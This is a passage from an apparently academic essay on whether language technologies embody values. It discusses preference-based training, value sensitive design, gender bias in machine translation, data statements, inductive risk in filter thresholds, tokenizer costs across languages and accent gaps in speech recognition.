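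Johnson and Verdicchio are more persuasive about disagreement. As with the spiked benches, people can agree on every fact about the Iron Dome and still dispute whether it stands for safety or domination.

### Behaviour that developers train in

In the cases of Tay and the job advertisement, nobody at the company wanted the result. In post-training, developers aim for a particular behaviour. If they use raters' choices between two answers, $a$ and $b$, they fit a score $r$, called a reward, so that

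$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

and change the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters prefer polite answers and the training works, the model becomes more polite. A copy on a laptop with no internet connection would be just as polite, long after the raters had gone home.

This politeness is missing from the code only because the code that runs a language model is short and mostly generic. Training changes the weights, which are also part of the artifact. Johnson and Verdicchio could answer that people still have to interpret the model's words as polite, and that ideas of politeness vary. But the same is true of a letter, and it seems natural to call a letter polite.

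The same distinction matters for Microsoft's chatbot Tay. If the program only repeated what users had just typed, the racism came mostly from them. If it had stored what it learned, it would have kept insulting people after the trolls left, and the artifact would have been racist as well as the system.

Training may still give a model a poor version of a value. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 frequently cited papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 per cent did not identify whose values they meant.

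Smart and colleagues argue that values get their meaning from particular cultures and situations, much of which a choice between two answers leaves out. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 per cent a gentle one. The reward formula then scores the blunt answer about 0.41 higher, and training pushes the model towards bluntness with everyone. The score does not record why the raters chose as they did, or whether the minority had a better reason.

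Some of the review's percentages are more reliable than others. Pairs of annotators agreed about 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values at all. The reviewed papers date from 2016 to 2024, so the review is a better guide to how the field began than to current practice.

Smart and colleagues' critique supports Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that values are social and open to interpretation, but it gives little support to their claim that artifacts cannot contain values. Smart and colleagues worry about the widespread use of systems trained on a narrow conception of value, which would hardly matter if the training left nothing of that conception in the systems.

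### Counting the people as part of the technology

Defenders of embodiment could also accept much of Johnson and Verdicchio's argument and say that the technology was always the whole sociotechnical system. Van de Poel already goes some way towards this with his relaxed definition for systems that nobody designed as a whole. Johnson and Verdicchio would still dislike the word "embody", but the two sides would disagree about less.

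Counting users as part of a technology makes it too easy to show that the technology embodies values. The users have values, so the technology does too, and Pitt could agree without changing his view of bridges. By the same reasoning, a blackboard embodies values if the teacher counts as part of it. The dispute began over whether the artifact contributes anything of its own, and including people in the artifact does not answer that question.

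A more useful question is what happens when one part changes and the rest stays the same. In the job-advertisement case, the skew would disappear if companies stopped paying extra to reach young women, or if the network kept the same advertisers but reserved an equal share of each job advertisement's views for women, so neither the auction nor the bidders produce the skew alone. Word's old dictionary depended much less on its surroundings, because it flagged "Esmae" no matter who was typing. But how much the flag mattered still depended on people, such as a teacher who might treat the underline as proof of a mistake.

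### Who is answerable

People care where the values are partly because they think the answer determines who is to blame. If the values are in the design, critics will demand a better one from the makers. If the values are in the use, the makers can blame the users, as defenders of gun manufacturers do. If the values are in the whole arrangement of technology and society, everyone shares responsibility, and each party can blame the others.

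Bijker and Law describe a disaster of this last kind. In October 1989 an earthquake brought down an elevated section of motorway in Oakland, California, and many drivers died between its two decks. The concrete pillars had vertical steel rods but no spiral ones. Engineers had worried about this, but the authorities had put off strengthening the pillars because political decisions about taxes had left too little money. Bijker and Law suggest that "we also get the technologies we deserve". This spreads the blame to voters but does not help much in deciding who should have acted.

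Latour goes further, arguing that people and things act only as parts of networks and that naming one of them as the agent is just a choice of emphasis. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, thinks this loses an important difference between things and moral agents in the usual sense, who can reason about right and wrong, have to meet moral standards and are responsible for their actions. A police officer and a speed bump can both slow down traffic, but drivers can argue with the officer, while they can only have the bump removed or rebuilt.

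Brey proposes the term *moral factor* for anything that helps bring about a moral outcome. People and things can both be factors, but only people bear responsibility. A factor can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. For the goal of safe driving, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, while a pothole that happens to slow cars is an accidental one. In these terms, the advertising auction is an accidental negative factor in women's access to jobs. The trolls were an intentional negative factor in what Tay posted, and Tay's way of learning was an accidental one.

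With this vocabulary, critics can study what an artifact contributes without arguing over whether a value is "in" it. The vocabulary does not determine how much blame each person deserves, which depends more on what people could foresee and prevent than on where the values are. The trolls meant to make Tay abusive, so they are clearly to blame. Microsoft is also to blame, because it let a program learn in public from anyone who wrote to it. The advertising network could perhaps claim surprise at first, but that excuse became much weaker once Lambrecht and Tucker published their results.

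With language models there are more people to consider. Puzio (2025), in *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, uses Latour's approach to draw attention to workers and companies that chatbot users rarely see. Raters who compare answers, for example, influence how a model behaves, but they usually follow someone else's instructions, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the result in the same way as the developers.

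Smart and colleagues agree with earlier critics that calling AI "misaligned" helps developers evade accountability. The term can make a harmful answer sound like an unforeseeable event inside the model, when it may have followed from ordinary decisions about data, computing and release. That danger is real, but a company that announces which values it trained for also gives critics a standard to hold it to.

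Smart and colleagues also report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed they were value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the claim. Even a good evaluation would have covered only the model, which is Anthropic's responsibility. What a reader learns from the archive also depends on which documents the search retrieves, what instructions the operator has written and whether anyone corrects mistakes, and the Parliament is responsible for those.

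## Value sensitive design and its use in language technology

Value sensitive design is a method for dealing with values while designers can still easily change a system, whereas questions of blame mostly come up after the system has done harm. Batya Friedman, an information scientist at the University of Washington, began developing the method with colleagues in the 1990s, as computers spread quickly through workplaces and homes.

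*Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* describes the method as a way to "intentionally embed desired values into new technologies". Its founders, Friedman, Kahn and Borning, are more guarded in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. They hold that a technology's properties make some values easier to support and others harder, while its use depends on people's goals. They therefore reject both the view that designers inscribe values into a technology and the view that social forces alone decide what it does. For example, an online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail helps colleagues hold each other to account but makes privacy difficult. If people object, the designers can change it, and the new version will in turn affect how people behave.

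This is close to the affordance account, but the method requires less. A designer only has to believe that some features have predictable effects on things people care about. Pitt could believe this and use the method himself, while still insisting that values are only in designers and users.

### Three kinds of bias

The method grew partly out of *Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 paper by Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. They call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. By this definition, a speech recogniser that mishears one person once is not biased, because the error isn't systematic. A children's reading tutor that works badly for adults isn't biased either, because it doesn't treat adults unfairly. Statistics can therefore show that a system's errors affect some groups more than others, but calling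 those errors bias also requires a moral judgement.

Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguish three kinds of bias by where they come from. *Preexisting bias* enters a system from society. Bender and Friedman, in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a program that rated how favourable restaurant reviews were. It scored reviews of Mexican restaurants lower than other reviews with similar star ratings, because the word "Mexican" often appeared near negative words in the text it had learned word meanings from.

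*Technical bias* comes from constraints or design decisions that look harmless. Plagiarism detectors, for example, search for long strings of words that match text online. MC Press Online's *Types of Algorithmic Bias* argues that this favours native speakers of English who copy, since they can more easily break up the strings with synonyms. The explanation is plausible, but measuring the difference would require a test on real essays.

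*Emergent bias* appears when people use a system in a setting, or with a population, that it was not designed for. Bender and Friedman cite speech recognisers as an example, because these systems work better for speakers who resemble those in the training data. The label fits best when a company builds a recogniser for one group and later sells it to another. If the company intended it for everybody, the mismatch existed at launch rather than emerging later through use.

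Bender and Friedman add that language data will always contain preexisting biases and that no NLP system can be immune to emergent bias. This is narrower than saying that no language technology is neutral, because some tools learn nothing from data, and a system that could become unfair in a new setting is not yet unfair.

### Three investigations

Value sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they learn more:

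- **Conceptual investigations** identify who is affected and which values are at stake, and define those values carefully enough to work with.
- **Empirical investigations** study the people, through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation.
- **Technical investigations** study how the technology itself supports or hinders a value, or design a new mechanism to support it.

An early project on web browsers used all three. The researchers wanted people to be able to give informed consent to cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. They first worked out that consent requires disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then compared versions of two leading browsers and found that both accepted every cookie by default in 1999, as they had in 1995. When they built and evaluated an alternative, they had to add minimal distraction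 as a criterion, because people who face too many requests stop reading them.

Designers who follow the method consider not only direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, but also *indirect stakeholders*, who never use the system but are affected by it. For example, hospitals and insurers use computerised medical records, but designers often neglected the privacy of the patients those records describe. Since nearly everyone is an indirect stakeholder in something, Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people who are strongly affected and to large groups who are somewhat affected.

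### Translating a pronoun that has no gender

Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it". *O bir doktor* means that somebody is a doctor, but a system translating it into ordinary English has to use "he" or "she", or avoid the choice.

A conceptual investigation would start by identifying the stakeholders. The direct stakeholders are the person who types the sentence and whoever reads the translation. The doctor is an indirect stakeholder, who may never find out that the translation a foreign hospital read describes her as a man. Women doctors in general are also indirect stakeholders if translations keep referring to doctors as "he". The values at stake include accuracy, fairness, ease of use, privacy and respect for people's identity.

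Designers have to define fairness before they can design for it. In translation, it might mean using "she" for a job in proportion to the share of women who hold it, using "she" and "he" equally often, or never stating a gender that the original leaves open. A system cannot generally satisfy all three definitions.

A technical investigation would look at how current systems choose pronouns. If "he" is the right continuation in 60 per cent of similar sentences in the corpus, a system that always picks the likelier word will write "he" every time. The 60 per cent is preexisting bias, if it is bias at all, and the increase to 100 per cent is technical bias.

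*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested six systems on sentences from six languages that lack gendered pronouns, including Turkish, Finnish and Persian. All six favored masculine pronouns where stereotypes could influence the choice. In sentences about leadership and professional success, Google Translate and GPT-4 used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones.

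Newer systems show a similar preference with nouns. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested fifteen systems on 1,827 sentences that mentioned people by occupation. The systems translated them from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish or French, and the researchers compared the genders in the translations with employment figures for the Basque Country. Every system favoured the masculine, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Basque Government's own translator. Women make up 96.5 per cent of housekeepers there, yet the systems on average used the masculine for housekeepers at more than twenty times men's share of the job.

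Grammar partly explains this, since Spanish and French default to masculine nouns for a person of unknown sex. A Spanish reader may not assume *el médico* is a man as readily as an English reader assumes "he" is. But grammar hardly explains the case of housekeepers, whom a Spanish speaker would usually expect to be women.

### What each solution costs

**Using the most frequent form** is quick and reads naturally. If designers take the frequencies from employment figures instead of the corpus, it also keeps mistakes to a minimum, but the mistakes all fall on the minority. Suppose that 90 of 100 sentences about nurses concern women. Always writing "she" gets ten sentences wrong, all of them about men. A designer might think it fairer to write "she" at random 90 per cent of the time, so that the output matches the profession. But if a proportion $p$ of the people are women, the expected share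 of errors is then

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

which comes to 18 in 100, nine about women and nine about men. The system now represents the profession perfectly and misdescribes nearly twice as many nurses. Murillo and colleagues measure how closely translations follow employment figures, which is useful for detecting a skew but would be a poor target to optimise.

Showing both the masculine and feminine forms leaves the decision to the user, who often knows which is correct. This works well for one short sentence, but a paragraph about three people of unstated gender has eight possible versions, and someone listening to a spoken translation cannot scan a list. Offering only two forms also leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

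A gender-neutral pronoun avoids adding a gender that the original does not specify. In English the natural choice is "they", but it can change the meaning. One of Zahraei and Emami's Finnish examples mentions a king and a queen, then calls one of them helpful and kind without indicating which. With "they", the sentence seems to praise both. Zahraei and Emami therefore chose "one", which is clearly singular but sounds odd, as they partly admit.

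They also retrained an open translation model on their sentences, which raised its accuracy on the test to 87.6 per cent, compared with 35.4 per cent for GPT-4. Most of that gap arose because they counted "one" as correct wherever the context left the gender open. Where the context settled the gender, GPT-4 did slightly better than the retrained model. Retraining also made the model worse at ordinary translation, and one quality score fell in all six languages. The narrow training may have caused this rather than the neutral pronoun, but a company would have to weigh the loss either way.

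**Asking the user** should be the most accurate solution when the user knows the answer. It is also the most tiresome, and the cookie project suggests that people who are asked in every other sentence will click whatever dismisses the question. It has a drawback for the doctor too, since the user may have to tell a company the doctor's gender when the doctor is not there to object.

The two benchmarks study systems, so value sensitive design would class them as technical investigations. Besides these arguments and benchmarks, designers would still need an empirical investigation, in which they ask users which mistakes they notice and ask the people described which ones they mind.

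### What translation products do

Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (2018) acknowledges that Google Translate used to render the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" with "he" and the same sentence about a nurse with "she". In 2018 Google Translate began to show both forms. A classifier first judged whether a sentence was eligible. If it was, the system requested feminine, masculine and ungendered translations, then decided whether to show two results or a single default. Google Research made that last step cautious to protect quality, and the system caught only about 60 per cent of the sentences it should have. Google left non-binary gender for later.

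In June 2026 the website still used this approach. According to Google's help page, users can get both feminine and masculine forms for single words in several languages, but for short phrases and sentences in fewer, and the feature does not work everywhere in the product. The page mentions no other forms. The two appear in alphabetical order, so an English-language user sees the feminine first. Alphabetical order is a modest example of the kind of rule that Friedman and Nissenbaum had in mind, since it looks neutral but always puts the same form first.

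Murillo and colleagues used Google's system through its programming interface, so their results do not show how often visitors to the website would have seen two forms. The results suggest that the underlying model still tends to produce masculine forms when it has to give one answer. Chatbot users can state the gender in advance or ask for a neutral version, but only those who have thought of the problem will do so.

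### Data statements

Value sensitive design entered NLP most directly in 2018, when Friedman and Emily Bender, a computational linguist, proposed *data statements*, which are structured descriptions of the language data behind a system. Medicine and psychology already expected researchers to describe the people they studied, but NLP papers often did not even name the language they worked on. Surveys of two conferences found that between 33 and 81 per cent of papers left this out, and the unnamed language always seemed to be English.

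A full data statement records:

- why the curators chose these texts
- the language and variety, such as English as spoken in Palo Alto
- the speakers' or writers' age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class, how many there were, and whether any had disordered speech
- the same kinds of personal detail about the annotators who labelled the data, and their training
- when and where people produced the language, whether they spoke, signed or wrote it, whether it was spontaneous, and for whom they meant it
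- the genre and topic
- the quality of any recordings
- anything else that matters, such as who the curators were
- the data statements of any older datasets that went into this one

Papers that only use the dataset carry a summary of 60 to 100 words. Bender and Friedman tried the format on labels for about 19,000 tweets, made for research on detecting hate speech. The original researchers had gathered their first search terms from feminist Facebook groups. This is a sensible way to find misogynist abuse, but someone buying a filter for another kind of abuse would want to know about it.

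A data statement does not change the system. A statement for a Turkish–English corpus might record that most of the English came from old newspapers. That would help a developer predict too many uses of "he", but the developer would still have to choose a pronoun. Bender and Friedman accept that precise facts about the writers of web text may be unavailable, and they think a data statement should then record the gap.

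In their follow-up, *Data Statements* (2024), McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman applied value sensitive design to the data statement itself. In May 2020 they held an online workshop where 38 practitioners from 16 countries wrote statements for 29 datasets, and they revised the format in response. McMillan-Major developed the format further with Deaf and Indigenous communities in *Language Dataset Documentation Design* (2023), and the UW Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024) presents a third version.

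The idea has spread mostly in diluted form. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, gives contributors a template called a data card, which draws partly on Bender and Friedman's proposal. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) describe this template and another for text-generation research in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*. But contributors fill in the cards by hand, according to *Datasets* (2021), so the template alone is little guide to how complete they are. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large corpus for training language models, came with both a data statement and a datasheet, a rival format for datasets of any kind that seemed to be more widely used. *Right the docs* (2023) found that many voice datasets did not describe their speakers, although accent and age strongly affect how well a speech recogniser works. McMillan-Major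 and colleagues leave further study of uptake to future work, so the evidence supports the claim that the practice is well known, but not that it is routine.

### Objections to the method

Friedman and colleagues claim that people everywhere hold certain values, although the values take different forms. Inuit families sharing an igloo, for instance, have no separate rooms but protect privacy through conventions. Alan Borning, a co-author of that claim, later thought it went too far. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), he and Michael Muller urged those who use value sensitive design to tone down its position on universal values. They also wanted researchers to say where their lists of values come from and to make clearer whether the participants or the researchers are speaking.

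The original claim about universal values is more qualified than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It covers only some values, and evidence about what people actually value could overturn it. It also gives designers little guidance. Even if people everywhere value courtesy, a Turkish speaker who has never had to mark gender in a pronoun may see nothing discourteous in either translation, while an English-speaking doctor who reads "he" about herself may be annoyed. Designers have to ask both of them, whether or not courtesy is universal.

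A more serious objection is that the method gives designers no way to decide which value should take priority. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in *What Values in Design?* (2011) that it moves too easily from what stakeholders happen to value to what a design ought to respect, and that it needs an ethical theory to handle conflicts. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren, in *Why Value Sensitive Design Needs Ethical Commitments*, add that without such a theory, designers cannot separate moral values from mere preferences. The founders' definition is open to this objection because it counts whatever people consider important in life as a value, which can include a preference such as morning tea. Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend a mid-level theory, more definite than a list of values but less ambitious than a complete system of ethics.

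Friedman and colleagues say that facts about what people want cannot determine what is right, and they give special weight to values with moral import. They advise designers to treat a conflict between values as a constraint and look for a design that eases it, as Google did by showing two forms. The method leaves room for moral commitments but does not supply them. For example, the team behind UrbanSim, a simulation for city planners, committed itself in advance to fairness, accountability and democracy, and left users to weigh contested aims such as cheap housing or open space.

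If nine in ten users want a single quick answer and a few non-binary people never want to be called "he" or "she", interviews will reveal the disagreement but not resolve it. An ethical theory might resolve it, but the designers would then have to defend the theory to people who reject it, and two reasonable theories could favour different pronouns.

In *Mapping Value Sensitive Design onto AI for Social Good Principles* (2021), van de Poel and Steven Umbrello argue that systems that learn pose a problem for the method. Such systems can drift away from the values their designers gave them, and their workings may be too opaque for anyone to foresee this. They propose adding principles written for AI, asking designers to promote good ends as well as avoid harm, and having them keep checking and redesigning systems after release. The method's founders had already advised designers to keep systems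 flexible because new conflicts emerge in use, so the proposal is more an extension of the method than a break from it.

Translation shows why the extra checking is necessary. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) examined models that translated "mechanic" only with masculine nouns when the gender was ambiguous. Versions that researchers had tried to debias still did so in Spanish, French and Russian, but every debiased version produced a feminine noun in Ukrainian. Researchers could only discover this difference by testing each language. Google's two-form display is easier to control because its designers wrote the rule for when to show both answers, but it still depends on a classifier to detect the ambiguity.

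## Choices that every builder of a language tool must make

The best argument that no language technology can be neutral comes from the philosophy of science. Most language tools produce uncertain results. A spelling checker flags words that are probably misspelled, and a speech recogniser outputs the words somebody probably said. Some results will be wrong, so the builder has to decide, knowingly or not, which errors matter more.

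### How sure a scientist has to be

The argument was originally about scientists. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, did not want to rest it on the familiar points that people choose which problems to study and that scientists have human biases. Defenders of value-free science could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that a good scientist tries to keep biases out. His own argument concerns the science itself:

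1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand far more evidence than someone testing whether a batch of belt buckles is sound. Researchers who follow statistical conventions are still deciding how much evidence is enough. Rudner quotes a textbook according to which the customary levels of significance, such as 5 per cent, became established "without any rigid theoretical justification".

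An obvious reply is that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey (1956) defended a version of this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Suppose that tests on a sample make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. If the scientist gives both the probability, each can weigh the consequences.

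Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which could also be mistaken. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other, but he considered the objection one of the weightiest against his view. He also admitted that his account does not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

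Jeffrey's position is easier for a scientist to hold than for someone who builds software, because a scientist can state a degree of belief and revise it later. A company that releases a program has to stop testing at some point and treat the program's estimates as good enough. This is acceptance in Rudner's sense, and how much testing is enough depends on what the program is for.

Philosophers now call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas revived the subject in 2000, and according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the view that science should be value-free seems to have lost ground among philosophers since then. As Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the view's earlier defenders wanted to keep at least the justification of theories free of values. Elliott explains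 in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that, for Douglas, values should not affect a scientist's assessment of how strong the evidence is, but should affect whether that strength is sufficient. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, shares Rudner's conclusion but says that critics rightly faulted his argument, and rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments.

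### A filter for abusive comments

The argument becomes precise when a program has to act on a probability. Suppose a website's filter estimates the probability $p$ that a comment is abusive, then either removes the comment or leaves it up. Let $c$ be the cost of removing a harmless comment and $m$ the cost of missing an abusive one. Removing the comment has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$, and leaving it has an expected cost of $pm$. The filter should therefore remove it when

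$$pm > (1-p)c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

This is an instance of the rule for rational choice that Jeffrey uses, and only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Judgement about costs | Threshold | A comment with $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| A miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal | 0.2 | The filter removes it |
| The two mistakes are equally bad | 0.5 | The filter leaves it |
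| A wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss | 0.8 | The filter leaves it |

The operators of a children's site might choose the first threshold, and the operators of a forum for political argument might choose the last. All three filters can use the same model and assign every comment the same probability. No further fact about a comment with a probability of 0.3 determines which threshold is right.

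A programmer may well set an abuse filter's threshold to 0.5 because it was the default, without considering how much harm each kind of mistake does. The filter then treats removing an acceptable post as equally bad as leaving up an abusive one. Setting the threshold to 1 so that nothing is removed does not avoid the problem either, since that makes sense only if abuse that stays up does no harm.

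The choice of threshold matters less as the filter improves. If every comment scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, the three thresholds in the table would give identical results. Elliott notes that Douglas likewise gives values a smaller role as uncertainty shrinks. But many comments will probably still score in the middle because they contain sarcasm or insults that friends use affectionately.

### Whether users can take over the decision

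The software equivalent of Jeffrey's solution is to give users a slider for setting the threshold. Whether this restores neutrality depends partly on whose values must be excluded. Elliott says that Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann take the value-free ideal to exclude only scientists' personal values, so a scientist who used stakeholders' values instead would respect it. Douglas's definition excludes social and ethical values, whoever holds them. The slider helps a good deal under the first definition, but under the second it only changes whose values determine the threshold.

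The builder still has to choose where the slider starts, and many people will never move it. The builder also decides what counts as abuse in the examples the filter learns from. Suppose the people who labelled those examples mistook a friendly dialect word for an insult. The filter might then give comments with that word a 0.3 probability of abuse when only one in twenty is abusive. A user who sets the threshold at 0.2 will lose all of those comments and won't be able to tell why from the slider. Jeffrey's doctor and vet, by contrast, could make good decisions because they had a good probability to start from.

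The people in Jeffrey's example were also deciding for their own patients. When a moderator moves the slider, the mistakes affect other people, who lose a harmless comment or have to read an insult. A slider that hides comments only from the reader who sets it is closer to Jeffrey's example, though a reader's tolerance for threats against a neighbour doesn't make the neighbour any safer.

### Which words a spelling checker accepts

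A spelling checker can flag a correct word or miss a misspelling. A longer dictionary makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. "Calender" is an English word for a machine that presses cloth or paper, so a checker that accepts it will miss a very common misspelling of "calendar". A builder who leaves the word out helps almost everyone but slightly inconveniences papermakers, whose correct uses of it will be flagged.

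That seems a sensible choice, but making it still means weighing some people's convenience against other people's. The same trade-off arises with names, since "Esmae" could be a girl's name or a typo for "Esme". The campaigners who got Microsoft to revise Word's dictionary counted the names that the checker wrongly flagged. Their figures don't measure how many real typos the longer dictionary lets through. That number may be tiny, but someone would have to measure it to show that the change had no downside.

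Rudner's argument does not apply to a program that counts the characters in a file, because counting them does not involve accepting an uncertain hypothesis. The program's builder still has to choose a convention. Unicode, the standard for storing text on computers, allows "é" to be either one unit or two, so two correct programs can give different counts. It is hard to see this choice as an ethical one until someone charges money based on the count.

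### How a tokenizer divides languages

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes or characters, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a training corpus, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common English words end up as single tokens, while words from languages that are rare in the corpus stay split into many tokens.

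In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted the tokens in the same 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. With the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced in 2024 and uses for GPT-5, the Spanish text took 1.23 times as many tokens as the English, the Yoruba 3.14 times and the Amharic 6.76 times. A customer who pays by the token therefore pays proportionally more for the same content. The model also takes longer to write it, and less of it fits into the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once.

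Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured 20 African languages and got rather different ratios with the same tokenizer:

| Language | Câmara: tokens for the whole text, relative to English | Somide: tokens per word, relative to English |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 1.62 | 2.26 |
| Hausa | 2.15 | 1.35 |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | 1.85 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 7.36 |

Câmara and Somide used different texts, but their counting methods probably explain more of the difference between their results. Zulu often uses one long word where English uses several, so its token count per word is high even when the total for the text is not so high. Yoruba uses more, shorter words for the same content. Customers pay for the whole text, so Câmara's ratios are the better guide to cost. Somide estimates that a busy chat service would cost \$338,743 a year in Yoruba and \$182,669 in English, but the Yoruba figure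 is probably too low.

Builders can change these ratios a great deal. On Somide's measure, the ratio for Amharic is 7.36 with GPT-5's tokenizer but 2.47 with that of Google's Gemma 4. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports 1.56 for Bengali with GPT-4o but about 4.5 with two downloadable models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which could reduce the savings for people who use downloadable models to save money. In Câmara's figures, Chinese takes fewer tokens than English with the Chinese companies' tokenizers (0.84 times as many with DeepSeek's and 0.90 with Qwen's) but more with OpenAI's (1.13 times as many).

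Câmara, who runs a company that develops language models, also tested a Brazilian tokenizer built mainly for Portuguese. For 11 of 13 languages of the global South that use the Latin alphabet, its ratio of tokens to those needed for English was lower than that of any of the six other tokenizers. For Guarani, the ratio was 1.61, compared with 2.11 for the best of the others. He concludes that such a vocabulary is more efficient for these languages. But the ratio would also fall if the tokenizer merely split English into more tokens, which it probably does. Comparing the Guarani token counts themselves would show how much Guarani speakers gain. In other scripts, the same tokenizer replaced up to half the text with an "unknown" marker.

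Builders are not responsible for all of the difference in how many tokens languages need. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes tokenizers that were each trained on a single language under comparable conditions, and the languages still needed different numbers of tokens. Working directly with bytes does not solve the problem, because the usual encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for an Amharic one, and model builders did not design that encoding. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares 200 languages and finds that, among those with few speakers, the ones in Latin script need relatively few extra tokens, while the others need many more.

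Builders choose what the tokenizer should optimise. Standard byte-pair encoding tries to make the corpus as a whole short, which favours the languages that make up most of it. In *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025) changed one step so that each merge helps whichever language is currently compressed least. This made the tokenized text slightly longer overall, but it reduced inequality between languages by up to 89 per cent, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content.

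Neither keeping tokenized text short overall nor treating languages equally is a neutral rule for choosing a vocabulary, and a builder has to prefer one or some mixture of the two. Unlike the choice of a filter's threshold, this choice would remain even if the builder knew everything, because a vocabulary has limited space and a token for one language can displace a token for another.

### Whose speech a recogniser serves

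Developers usually judge speech recognisers by word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. In a 2020 study, Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, as *TRIDENT* (2025) recounts. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes such gaps mainly to training data dominated by Standard American English. It also describes systems that fail to recognise the "be" of African American English in sentences like "she be working", meaning she usually works.

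Those five systems are now old, but newer ones still show the gap. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard accent, American or southern British, with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had started to widen again.

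The researchers picked the worst accent in each set, so the gaps they report are larger than those a typical speaker with a minority accent would face. Sixteen systems are too few to detect slow improvement reliably, so the results show that progress is unsteady, not that it is absent. The newest system they tested came out in November 2025.

The most useful result may be how rarely developers test their systems on different accents. The technical reports for these systems describe 61 evaluations on English benchmarks, and only 12 took accent differences into account. Meta's MMS, built to cover more than a thousand languages, was tested on five English benchmarks, none of them concerned with accents. On one set of sentences, its error rate for speakers whose English is influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher than that of an earlier system. Metzger and colleagues call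 the choice of benchmarks an implicit language policy. The higher error rate could have arisen without anyone at Meta wanting to exclude Ugandans, because developers who don't test a new system on a group's speech will not notice when it fails that group.

Even a developer who does test everyone has to combine the results. Suppose a company is choosing between two speech recognisers, and nine in ten of its customers have a standard accent. One recogniser gets 5 per cent of words wrong for those customers and 25 per cent for everybody else. The other gets 7 and 12 per cent wrong. The first has the lower average, 7 per cent compared with 7.5, so the company will choose it if it goes by the average, but will choose the second if it cares more about its worst-served customers. For a service that transcribes emergency calls, the second seems clearly better.

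A company that wants to serve a neglected group can often do so. *TRIDENT* reports that a large version of OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 89 per cent on Jamaican Patois, while a smaller version reached 30 per cent after further training on Patois recordings.

### What machine-learning researchers say they value

Researchers rarely describe their choices in terms of Ugandan callers or Amharic readers. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined what researchers do write in 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions sentence by sentence and noted every quality the writers presented as desirable.

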